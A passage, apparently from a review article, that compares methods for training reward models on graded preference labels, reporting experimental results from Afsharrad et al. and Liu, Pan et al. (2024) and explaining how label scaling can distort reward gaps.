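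Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method with three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, 12 combinations in all. The symmetric version had the best average score in seven, one of the three older methods in four, and a variant with a different loss in one. These benchmarks test only whether a model ranks the better response higher.

The symmetric version did better at predicting the labels themselves. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the exact label 30 per cent of the time and came within one level 73 per cent of the time. The best results for the older methods, with thresholds added after training, were 16 and 49 per cent. The symmetric version was exactly right 60 per cent of the time on its own training data, which means that much of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new comparisons.

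Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the new model's mistakes were much smaller than those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the new model ranked two responses wrongly, their rewards differed by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the Bradley-Terry model. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the penalty keeps the new model's rewards small and nothing similar limits the Bradley-Terry rewards. We would first have to divide each average by a typical reward gap in that model. The new model also made fewer mistakes, 282 compared with 433, and this count doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

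### Labels that are unbiased on average

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives soft labels a definite meaning by requiring the average label for a pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Each label is a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first response and the available labels are "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) and "better" (1). The condition holds if 60 per cent of labels are "better" and 40 per cent are "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

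Under this condition, Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels and plain choices lead to the same average loss for every possible reward model. With unlimited data, both therefore identify the same rewards, and graded labels add no information about intensity beyond what choice frequencies provide. Graded labels help when comparisons are limited, because each label contains less random variation and a reward model can learn more from it.

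Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. The label then measures agreement. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, so correcting the error would get the strongest label, even if the correction matters little.

In their experiments, an existing reward model generated labels that met the condition. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7 per cent with two levels to 80.2 per cent with three and 81.0 per cent with five. On new examples from the data set used for training, the differences were less than half a percentage point.

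The experiments didn't test whether human annotators meet the condition. If annotators choose "slightly better" for a response that 60 per cent of people would prefer, the label's value of 0.75 implies a reward gap of 1.10, whereas the true share implies a gap of 0.41. More labels of the same kind would not correct this error.
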